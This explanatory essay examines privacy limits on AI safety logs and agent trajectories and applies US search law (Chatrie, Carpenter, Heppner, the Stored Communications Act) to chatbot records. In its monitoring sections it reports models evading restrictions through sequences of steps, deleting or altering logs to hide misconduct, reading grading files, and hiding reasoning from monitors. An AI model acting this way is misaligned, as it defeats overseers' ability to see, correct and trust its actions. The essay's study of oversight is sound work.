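# Privacy limits on logging and analysing AI agent and user activity for safety oversight

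## What safety monitoring records, and about whom

Companies that run AI systems record what people ask their systems and what the systems do in response. They use these records for billing, for repairs and often for training the next model. They also search them for safety problems, such as a customer planning a cyberattack or a model deleting files without permission. A *safety log* is the record of prompts, outputs, reasoning and tool use that a company stores for this purpose, and almost everyone who appears in one has done nothing to attract suspicion.

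The law of searches has long dealt with versions of this problem. Police go through the papers, phone records or movements of many innocent people in the hope of finding a guilty one, and courts decide how far they may go. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided one such case, *Chatrie v. United States*, about police access to location records held by a technology company. Under a related test called *proportionality*, European courts and regulators ask whether an interference with privacy is necessary and no greater than its aim justifies. The American constitutional rules bind governments, not companies, so they are only an analogy for much of what an AI company does with its own logs. The strength of that analogy depends on what the logs contain and whom they describe.

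### The layers of a log

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use "log" for any record of an AI system's use: the model's inputs and outputs, what its tools returned, and details such as timestamps and error codes. A chatbot's log is mostly conversation. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop, choosing each next step and using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Its log is an *agent trajectory*, the step-by-step record of one task.

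Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's clinic appointment and answer an email from the user's sister, who has left her husband and would like to come and stay from Thursday. The agent reads the email, checks the calendar, signs in to the clinic's booking page, books a slot for the following Tuesday and replies to the sister. A provider need not keep every layer of the record of this task, but one that did would hold roughly the following.

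| Layer | About the user | About the sister | About the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data | Name, email address, payment details, device, time of the request | Her name and number, if the user has connected an address book | Nothing |
| Prompts and outputs | The request, and the agent's report that it has finished | That she wrote, and the reply she received | Its name, the old time and the new one |
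| Chain-of-thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) | A guess that the user has kept the appointment private | A guess about her state of mind | A guess about what kind of treatment it offers |
| Tool calls and returned content | Calendar entries, search terms, other messages in the mailbox listing | Her whole email, perhaps with years of earlier messages quoted beneath | The booking page, the doctor's name, the confirmation |
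| System-level events | Programs started and files opened on the user's machine | An attachment saved to disk | The address of its booking server and the moment of contact |
| Monitor scores and reviewers' notes | A risk score for the task, and a comment if someone looked | Any line of her email that a reviewer copied out | Any detail of the appointment that a reviewer copied out |

Account data link the other records to a person. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction history, as well as data that a browser or phone sends automatically, such as its IP address and the time of each request. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also covers names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment information. Overseers want account data because they need to know whom to ban, and because someone can spread a prohibited project across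 several accounts.

Most misuse by people would show up in prompts and outputs, since someone who wants help with a crime generally has to ask for it. Prompts and outputs also contain more information than people gave to earlier kinds of software. *PromptPET* (2026) points out that the maker of a web browser ordinarily has no part in what a user does on a page, while an agent performs better the more its user reveals. The agent in the example writes the sister a better letter if it knows about the marriage.

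The chain-of-thought interests overseers because it can show what a model was trying to do, which is often unclear from its actions alone. A *monitor* is a program, usually another AI model, that reads activity and flags some of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 tests covering 24 environments to compare monitors that could read the reasoning with monitors given only actions and final answers. The monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting.

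Logs of a model's reasoning raise an unusual privacy problem because they can contain statements about people that no person ever made. For example, a model trying to be discreet might reason that the user seems not to have told their sister about the clinic, so the reply should leave it out. The reply then omits the clinic, but the log contains a record of what the user was keeping private and from whom.

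Overseers may soon be unable to rely on written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. The researchers acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will perform, but they expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. If so, overseers will probably collect more of the other layers.

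Of these records, tool calls and returned content hold the most information about other people. A full trajectory keeps what the agent read as well as what it sent, and an agent reads a good deal that it never uses. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) measures how agents handle personal information. In its tests, 79.2% of the tracked items entered the agent's context, which is the text a model has in front of it while it works. The agent's final action disclosed such an item in 46.8% of tasks. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first counts items and the second counts tasks.

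Some of that material is dangerous in itself. *Soei* (2026) covers five months of one software developer's work with agents and reports strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 16 of 45 sessions. Of the 1,326 affected records, 44 were the developer's own prompts and the rest came from the agents, which repeated these strings in their messages and passed them into commands. The data come from only one developer, and developers handle more credentials than most people, but the copying doesn't seem specific to coding. An agent that signs in to a clinic's booking page with the user's password could leave that password in the log in the same way.

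OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the main argument for keeping whole trajectories rather than just the suspicious steps. During internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods, staff saw it work around restrictions through sequences of steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access, then built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and can stop the session. In the errand, the agent may open the clinic's confirmation and write to the sister, but it should not attach the confirmation to the letter. A monitor can detect that only if it has a record of both the confirmation and the letter.

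A trajectory is still the agent's own account of what it did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script. The trajectory shows a single command, but not which files the script opened or which outside computers it contacted. The paper's tool runs at the operating-system level and records every program started, file opened and host contacted. The researchers ran agents three times on each of 77 tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the ordinary tests of the result, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%.

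Independent records matter more if an agent might tamper with the others. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI found that some of its models tried to conceal misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions. This is a strong reason to keep a log the agent cannot reach, and also a reason for that log to record everything else that happens on the user's machine while the agent runs.

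The top layer consists of judgments. A simple monitor searches for fixed words. When Dubois and colleagues searched a set of agent transcripts for refusals this way, they missed many because models word refusals so differently. A model-based monitor assesses meaning instead and attaches a score or label. In *human review*, a person then reads what the monitor flagged. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the turns around a flagged moment, for instance five before and five after, which can be more informative than reading the entire transcript. In the errand, five turns either side of the sister's email would cover most of the job.

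Scores and notes are new information about people, and they can be wrong. They can also omit what matters most to the people concerned. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data. Keeping everything does not fix this, and it exposes credentials and private records to developers and auditors who do not need them.

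### Users, employees, customers and bystanders

The user in the example has at least accepted the provider's terms, and can change settings and delete conversations, though OpenAI keeps some data longer for safety, security or legal reasons.

Employees have less privacy. OpenAI tells people who join a business account that the account's administrators may be able to open their content. If the user ran the errand from a work account, the user's employer may be able to read the sister's email about her marriage.

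Customers of a business that deploys an agent are further removed from the model's provider. Suppose the clinic replaces its telephone line with a booking agent built on some provider's model. The patient who talks to it is the clinic's customer, not the provider's, and may not know which company's model is answering. OpenAI's consumer policy does not apply to content that the company processes for its business customers. Contracts between OpenAI and those businesses govern that content, and the patient is not a party to them. Yet the case for logging is strongest here. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a medical agent capable of catastrophic error must be open to audit, but that the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

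The logs also record bystanders who never used the system, such as the sister, her husband, who appears as the man she left, and the doctor named on the booking page. None of them has an account, a settings page or any notice that a record exists. Bystanders can enter the account layer too. When a user connects an address book, OpenAI uploads the contacts, checks which of them already use its services and tells the user if others join later. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found several systems that gave technical staff detailed trajectories but offered no equivalent record to the person whose work, account or transaction the agent had changed.

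This last group is the hardest to fit into any consent-based scheme, because a provider can ask its users to agree to monitoring but has no practical way to ask everyone who writes to those users.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

The best public figures on monitoring at scale come from OpenAI, which in March 2026 described a system that monitors its own staff's coding agents for *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what the people in charge intended. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models. It received everything the agent saw and did in each session, along with the agent's chain-of-thought, and covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It reviewed activity after it happened, and more serious cases went to human reviewers within about 30 minutes.

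The system monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

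With 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of records, fewer than 1 in 10,000 records raised one, and the share was even smaller outside the deliberate tests. Nearly all the records the monitor read therefore gave a reviewer no reason to look at them.

That ratio may mean that serious misbehaviour was rare, or that the monitor missed some. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found others. But this is a limited test, because employees can report only what they notice, and an agent that could evade the monitor would probably fool them too. The burden on privacy is the same either way, because the monitor has to read ordinary records before it can rule them out.

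The people in these logs were also an unusually easy case for privacy, because they were staff using their employer's systems at work, mostly to write code. Logs from a consumer service can include details about users' relatives and medical care. The monitoring system has also changed since then. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a stage of automated investigation, with people responding at the end. Each stage presumably leaves its own records.

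### Warrants, and whom they bind

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A *search* here means a government intrusion on someone's property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy. For many searches, including most searches of homes and phones, police need a *warrant*, which is a judge's written permission. To get one, an officer swears to facts that show *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability that the place to be searched contains evidence of a crime. The warrant must also have *particularity*, meaning that it specifies what officers may search and what they may look for. A warrant for one user's messages to one clinic in one week would probably be specific enough, but a warrant for everything the provider holds would not. A *subpoena* is a demand for records that usually needs only to be relevant to an investigation, and often no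 judge sees it beforehand.

These constitutional rules restrain only federal, state and local governments. An AI company's monitor can score the errand, and its reviewer can open the sister's email, without a judge finding probable cause. Contract law, privacy statutes, European data protection law and other laws do restrain companies, but they apply different tests. The constitutional rules become relevant when a log passes from the company to the state. OpenAI's policy provides for disclosure to authorities where the law requires it, and where the company decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken the law or its terms. If police obtain a record from the company without a warrant, a court must first decide whether that was a search of the user.

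## When government access to an AI record is a search

Courts use two tests to decide whether the government has carried out a search, and meeting either is enough. Under the older, property-based test, officers search when they physically intrude on something the Fourth Amendment lists ("persons, houses, papers, and effects"). In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court found a search because police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. The other test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth without entering it. Under *Katz*, the government searches when it intrudes on something a person has tried to keep private, if society accepts that person's expectation of privacy as reasonable.

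When police ask an AI company for a chat log, an employee copies the file and sends it, so the police don't physically intrude on the user's property. Users who object therefore rely mainly on *Katz*, which treats government access as a search if it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. The government usually replies that users gave up their privacy when they typed the prompt into a company's system.

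### The third-party doctrine and its limits

Lawyers call this reply the *third-party doctrine*. It holds that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the privacy of information that a person voluntarily gives to someone else. The doctrine rests on two cases from the 1970s, which the US Supreme Court recounted in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the government had obtained a depositor's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from a bank. The Court found no search, because the depositor had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. The Court reasoned that anyone who gives a bank information takes the risk that the bank will pass it to the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers that a landline customer had dialled.

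A broad reading of these cases would leave AI users' prompts without Fourth Amendment protection, because every prompt goes to a company. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that such a reading would remove a potentially vast amount of digital information from the Amendment's protection.

Courts have since narrowed the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, ruled that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of emails that a commercial provider holds, and that the government needs a warrant to compel the provider to produce them (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*). In a qualification that matters for safety monitoring, the court allowed that a provider might defeat its customers'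 expectation of privacy if it announced an intention to audit, inspect and monitor their email.

The Supreme Court set its own limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies at Radio Shack shops suspected Timothy Carpenter and used a court order, but no warrant, to make phone companies produce records of the cell sites his phone had connected to. The records located him about 101 times a day, each time within a sector of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search.

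The Court declined to apply *Miller* and *Smith* for two reasons. First, cell-site records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques or dialled numbers. Second, phone users do not truly "share" these records, because a phone produces them automatically and people can hardly take part in modern life without one. The Court called its decision narrow, and lower courts then struggled to apply it to other technologies, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

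### Chatrie v. United States

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage suggested he had been talking on a mobile phone as he approached. The police could not identify him, so they turned to Google's Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's position every two minutes or so, to within about 20 metres. Over 500 million people had switched it on.

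A magistrate gave the police a *geofence warrant*, which makes a company produce data about the phones inside a marked area at a given time. Google supplied the data in three steps. First, it gave the police location data, without names, for all 19 users whose phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The officers then chose nine of these users, and Google supplied two hours of each user's movements, including those outside the circle. Finally, the officers chose three users, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery.

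The magistrate had no role in the choices at the second and third steps. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that officers first asked for the wider data on all 19 users and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. Even the data on the remaining nine users showed people going to homes, a school and a hospital.

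Chatrie asked the trial judge to exclude the evidence. The judge thought the warrant was unlawful but let the evidence in because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The appeals court split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

The Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that there had been a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices and relied on *Carpenter* throughout. Location History is more precise than cell-site data and so reveals more. It is also more personal, since people can edit it and use it as a journal of their movements. Kagan compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Obtaining two hours of data was a search, just as obtaining seven days of data had been in *Carpenter*.

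The government's main answer to *Carpenter* was that Location History is optional. Only about a third of Google account holders had turned it on, and the government argued that they had chosen to share their location. Kagan replied that Google had prompted people repeatedly, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and had not told them how often or how precisely it would record their location. Her larger objection was that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves some choice, such as sending an email or adding a calendar entry, and little on a phone would stay protected if each choice counted as sharing. She concluded that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users ...".

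Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would drop the *Katz* test, which he considers unconnected to the Constitution's text and impossible to apply predictably. He asked whether the data was one of Chatrie's "effects", a word that covered most personal property in the eighteenth century. Google's terms called the data the user's information. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorised access. To Gorsuch that looked like ownership, and people still own property they leave with someone else, as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet. He therefore concluded that the government searched Chatrie's property when it made Google look through the data.

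Six justices found a search, two found none, and one did not say, although the result is usually described as 6–3. Justice Samuel Alito argued both that the Court should not have taken the case and that there had been no search. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* itself and agreed with most of his argument that there had been no search. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part about not taking the case, so he did not say in this case whether there had been a search.

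Alito thought *Miller* settled the matter because Chatrie gave Google the data in return for a service, and Google used it for its own business, including advertising. He also asked where the new rule would stop, since bank records can show that someone has visited a psychiatrist or donated to a church, and under *Miller* the police need no warrant for them. Gorsuch raised much the same question from the other side, asking why a phone's location is "not truly shared" with Google when a customer's transactions are shared with the bank. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the majority never fully answered this. Kagan said that location data is more revealing and less willingly shared, but she did not say how revealing, or how unwillingly shared, data must be before government access to it is a search.

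The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether each of the three steps had probable cause and enough particularity. Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the second and third steps did not. Chatrie may still gain nothing from the ruling, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in good-faith reliance on a warrant. Carpenter lost on good-faith grounds after winning in the Supreme Court. The technique has also mostly disappeared, because Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

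### The argument that chat logs are protected

*Chatrie* does not mention AI, but its reasoning suggests an argument about AI records:

1. A chat log is one of the user's own private papers, even though a company stores it.
2. Chat logs reveal intimate details of the user's life.
3. People do not truly share their chats with an AI company by using its service.
4. So the third-party doctrine does not apply, and the government conducts a search when it makes the company hand over a log.

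The claim that a chat log is a private paper is plausible as a description. People return to old conversations, continue them and delete them. If a list of places counts as a personal journal, a conversation in which someone describes their week should too. The model wrote about half of the text, but a reader can usually infer the user's questions from its answers.

Suarez and Mieczkowski think that chat logs deserve protection, but it is unclear whether the law accepts this yet, and they warn other defence lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone. In that case, the Court held that police conduct a search when they access a phone user's location records. It mentioned email and documents only as comparisons in reaching that holding, and lower courts need not follow such remarks. Suarez and Mieczkowski would therefore use *Warshak* to establish the privacy interest in the text of a prompt, and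 *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the user gave up that interest.

They are right that the remarks don't bind lower courts, but the remarks carry more weight than most passing comments. Kagan argued that location records deserve protection partly because they resemble email and documents, a comparison that would make little sense if police could read those freely. Gorsuch, who rejects her method, also listed email, photos and calendars among the things that remain the user's, which brings the number of justices supporting protection for such records to six. A judge could still confine the case to location, as many did with *Carpenter*, but would then have to explain why the Constitution protects a record of where someone has been but not their diary.

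Alito objected that the police never obtained Chatrie's files, only a spreadsheet of facts that Google drew from them, and that nobody owns facts about where they were. This objection also has less force when investigators ask for a chat log, because they want the user's actual words.

Chat logs can reveal a lot about a person. The Congressional Research Service reports that in one arson prosecution, the government quoted the defendant asking ChatGPT whether a person is "at fault" if a cigarette starts a fire. Suarez and Mieczkowski note that a search query is a few words, whereas a prompt is often a paragraph in which someone reasons aloud and discloses a motive. One objection to treating access to these logs as a search is that many chats are about recipes or spreadsheets. The Supreme Court's answer is that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how intimate the information turns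 out to be. An officer who opens a front door and sees only the doormat has still searched the house. A stronger objection is that people choose what to tell a chatbot, while a phone tracks its owner's location all day. The Court in *Carpenter* was concerned partly because people could not avoid creating the record.

The claim that users have not truly shared their chats is the easiest to challenge. Kagan explained true sharing as "wanting a third party to see or use" the information. Location History ran in the background, whereas a user writes a prompt and sends it to the company's model so that the model will use it. An email provider carries a message to someone else, but a chatbot prompt is meant for the company's own system. A government lawyer could therefore compare a prompt to a cheque, which a customer gives to a bank to act on.

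The best reply is that the same is true of several things Kagan listed. People add entries to Google Calendar so that Google will remind them, and they used Location History so that Google would make a timeline and suggest routes. In each case they want software to process the information, which is different from wanting the company's staff to know it. That distinction is consistent with *Miller*, where the Court mentioned that bank employees saw the cheques in the ordinary course of business.

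Safety monitoring makes the reply harder to defend, because AI companies do have people read some chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) describes another suit, in which OpenAI argues that the plaintiff agreed to terms under which prompts may go to third parties. Neither suit will decide what the police may do, because both concern a company's use of its users' data, but a prosecutor could quote OpenAI's argument to show that users knew their chats were not private. A company that tells users it scans every conversation and has staff read the worst ones also comes close to the monitoring exception that the *Warshak* judges described.

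*Chatrie* makes it less likely that a company's openness about safety monitoring would remove its users' constitutional protection, which would be a strange result. Google used location data for advertising and told users that it might share the data with law enforcement. Alito thought this was decisive, but the majority disagreed. However, Kagan relied partly on how little Google had explained, and that reasoning may help AI users less because they at least know exactly what they typed.

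A court might also ask whether using a chatbot is one of the "ordinary things" people do on phones. Kagan refused to set a percentage, but chatbot use would probably have met one. By early 2026, more than 800 million people were using one AI platform every week, compared with the 500 million who had turned on Location History. Read literally, her sentence would protect a chat on a phone but perhaps not the same chat on a laptop, though a court seems very unlikely to draw that line.

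These premises apply differently to agent trajectories than to chats. In the clinic errand, the user never decided to send the company a week of calendar entries or a list of other messages in the mailbox. The agent collected them as it worked, much as a phone collects locations. A trajectory is less obviously the user's own paper than a chat is, since the user may never look at it, but the user has also done less to share it.

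The argument probably succeeds for the text of ordinary chats. An appeals court's ruling on email supports it, as does reasoning from six justices. But this is still a prediction about what judges will do, and some have already taken a different view.

### Heppner and the rulings on AI records

Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan wrote the leading decision on the other side. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to work out a possible defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of evidence.

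In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim that Heppner's chats with Claude were privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and the chats were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained its models on them and might disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff also quoted a January 2026 order from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which the judge said that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations which they "voluntarily disclosed" to the platform and which it "retains in the normal course of its business".

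This ruling was about privilege. The agents had a warrant for Heppner's home and his lawyers did not challenge it, so Rakoff had no reason to consider whether the government had searched anything improperly. Privilege is also easier to lose than Fourth Amendment protection. Courts read privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them. A client who shows a lawyer's letter to a friend will often lose the privilege, but the police would still need a warrant to take the letter from the client's desk.

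Even so, the reasoning would matter if other judges applied it to Fourth Amendment cases. The phrases from the copyright order closely match those in *Miller*, where the customer had "voluntarily conveyed" the records and the bank's staff saw them in the ordinary course of business. But Rakoff wrote four months before *Chatrie*, which will make it harder for prosecutors to argue that voluntary disclosure and routine storage settle the matter. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, also call the decision flawed as a ruling on privilege, and suggest that under its logic a defendant would lose privilege by using an AI translator to talk to a lawyer.

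In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. In June another Manhattan judge, in *United States v. Kim*, refused to cancel a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that the judge declined to decide whether the records included privileged material but left the defendant free to claim privilege over specific items later. Because the government already had a warrant, the judge did not have to decide whether the law required one.

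In December, in lawsuits brought by victims, families and the government of British Columbia, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to make public the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's ChatGPT conversations, with narrow redactions. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had not given specific and compelling reasons for keeping them secret. The dispute was about sealing court records, and it shows that a log can become public without a police search.

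State constitutions may protect AI records more than the Fourth Amendment does. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held under its state constitution that people have a privacy interest in their Google search history. It also held that copying the history interfered with the user's possession of it, a holding Justice Gorsuch cited in support of his property approach. A court that protects search queries would have little reason to deny the same protection to AI prompts.

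### What the Stored Communications Act requires

Courts have had few chances to rule on the constitutional question because investigators have generally obtained warrants anyway. One reason they do so is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when email services, phone companies and cloud storage firms may disclose customers' communications and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure. Under Section 2703, the government can use a subpoena to get basic details such as a customer's name and address, but it needs a court order for other account records and a warrant for the contents of communications.

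The Act was written for email and remote storage, but Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it also covers chatbots. She points out that courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though one end is a computer. They have also treated search queries and text entered in web forms as contents. She cites the surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who reach the same conclusion about prompts based on the Act's legislative history. She also counts a chatbot's answers as contents, because the law defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication.

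Federal investigators seem to agree. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI, which a Homeland Security agent in Maine sought in 2025, cited section 2703. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may simply have copied the wording from an email warrant. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

OpenAI says it discloses user content only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, but xAI's policy asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", so it is unclear what xAI would accept before disclosing a conversation. Disclosures have been few so far. OpenAI disclosed data from just over 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to a Washington Post review quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

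The constitutional question still matters despite the statute. The statute allows the government to obtain some older stored content without a warrant, which the court in *Warshak* held unconstitutional. A Fourth Amendment right would also survive if Congress weakened or repealed the Act. Courts generally do not exclude evidence just because investigators broke the Act, but they may exclude it for a Fourth Amendment violation, subject to the good-faith exception.

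None of this protects a chat that the police read on the user's own phone. They usually need a warrant to search the phone, but not if its owner agrees. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that most people agree.

### Reasoning, risk scores and a sister's email

The doctrine fits chats better than it fits the other items in a safety log. No court seems to have considered those other items, so the analysis below applies the existing tests to the clinic errand.

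The user may never have been able to see the guess in the agent's chain-of-thought that the user has kept the appointment private. Under Gorsuch's approach, that seriously weakens the user's claim to protection. He treated Location History as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and users can do few of these things with hidden reasoning. For the same reason, the majority's comparison with a personal journal fits hidden reasoning badly.

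The privacy test gives a better result for the user. As Kagan observed, most people do not know that cell-site records exist and would never try to retrieve them, yet *Carpenter* protects them. An agent's reasoning also largely restates what the user asked and what the agent read. If the police needed a warrant for the prompt but not for the reasoning, they could learn most of the prompt by requesting the reasoning. The reasoning probably also counts as contents under the Stored Communications Act, because it is information about the substance of the user's message. A provider could object that the reasoning was never part of any communication, because the model wrote it for its own use. The Act's wording gives that objection reasonable support, but accepting it would defeat much of the Act's purpose.

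A monitor's risk score is closer to the bank's records in *Miller*. The company produces it for its own purposes, to express its judgment about the user. The user did not write it, does not consult it and has no obvious claim to own it. Phone companies also make cell-site records for their own purposes, but a risk score is a program's output about the user rather than a record of where the user was.

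A score that is only a number reveals little, but a label such as "possible self-harm", with a reviewer's note that quotes the conversation, reveals what the user said. The quotation should get the same protection as the chat it came from. The government can fairly argue that the number alone is an ordinary business record, which it could obtain under the Stored Communications Act without a full warrant. Investigators might then use a high score to help show probable cause for obtaining the chat itself, so weak protection for scores can also weaken protection for the chats they describe.

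The sister's email is the most difficult item. She didn't share it with the company, but she did send it to the user, and the Supreme Court has long held that people who confide in someone take the risk that the listener will repeat it. Courts often apply the same idea to letters and emails once they arrive. The delivered copy then belongs to the recipient on both a property view and a privacy view.

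So the user can probably object if the government takes the email from the trajectory without a warrant, but the sister probably cannot, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Alito made this point when he said that Chatrie could not invoke the privacy of a church inside the geofence. If the Stored Communications Act covers the trajectory, the warrant requirement would protect the sister's words too, since it applies to contents regardless of who wrote them. But that protection is indirect, because a warrant for the user's account requires probable cause about what is in the account, not about her. If the user consents to disclosure, or the police read the email on the user's phone, the sister will usually have no grounds to object and may never find out.

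## The mosaic theory: when many small observations become a search

The *mosaic theory* is the view that collecting enough records can be a search even if collecting any one of them is not. The name compares each record to a mosaic tile, which shows almost nothing by itself. The number of records matters more when a court might not protect them individually, as with login times or a car's positions on public roads. If a court protects the text of every chat, the police need a warrant whether they want one chat or a thousand.

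The argument for the theory goes roughly like this:

1. The government conducts a search when it learns something that a person reasonably expects to keep private.
2. A long record of someone's activity reveals habits, beliefs and relationships that no single entry reveals.
3. People reasonably expect that nobody will compile such a record about them, even if they know that strangers may see individual entries.
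4. So the government conducts a search when it obtains a long record, even if obtaining each entry alone would not have been a search.

Premise 1 restates the *Katz* test. Critics mostly dispute premise 3, or doubt that courts can say how long a record must be for premise 2 to hold.

### From a tracked Jeep to a photographed city

*The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) traces the theory to a drugs case in Washington, D.C. In 2004 a task force began to suspect Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, and Lawrence Maynard, the club's manager, of selling cocaine on a large scale. Officers obtained a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep that Jones drove, but they attached it a day too late and outside the area the warrant covered. The tracker reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds while it was moving. Over 28 days it produced more than 2,000 pages of locations, which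 helped connect Jones to a house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine.

Prosecutors could no longer rely on the warrant, so they argued that police had not needed one. They cited *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police used a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court had ruled that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have watched the car go by.

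In the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that a month of tracking was different from observing a single trip. A stranger might see any one of Jones's trips, but the chance that a stranger would see all of them was "essentially nil". The trips also revealed more together than separately, as when a woman visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a shop for baby supplies. Ginsburg took the principle from a freedom-of-information case in which the Supreme Court had let the FBI withhold people's criminal histories. Every conviction was already on public record in some courthouse, but the Court thought a compiled summary was different from scattered files.

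Kerr named the theory the same day in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*. He pointed out that all three federal appeals courts that had previously considered GPS trackers had found no search.

Some of Ginsburg's colleagues wanted the full court to rehear the case. Their dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, objected that Jones had no privacy in any single location and yet had "somehow acquired" it in the total. This objection fails because a collection can reveal more than its parts, as the gynaecologist example shows. The dissenters have a better case against premise 3, because police have always been free to follow a suspect for weeks. Kerr says people used to call that good police work.

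When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones*, the majority relied on the tracker's physical attachment and did not need the theory. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that came close to adopting it. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, reasoned that people expect police not to record every movement of their car for a month, because until recently police couldn't have done so. He accepted brief tracking on public streets and did not say when tracking becomes too long, but he wrote that the police had "surely" crossed the line before four weeks. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, more concerned with government power, would ask whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will".

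In *Carpenter*, a majority of the Court drew on those opinions to hold that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements". It left open whether police conduct a search when they obtain fewer than seven days of phone records. That reservation made sense only if the amount of data could matter, and many lower courts took it as permission to apply the mosaic theory.

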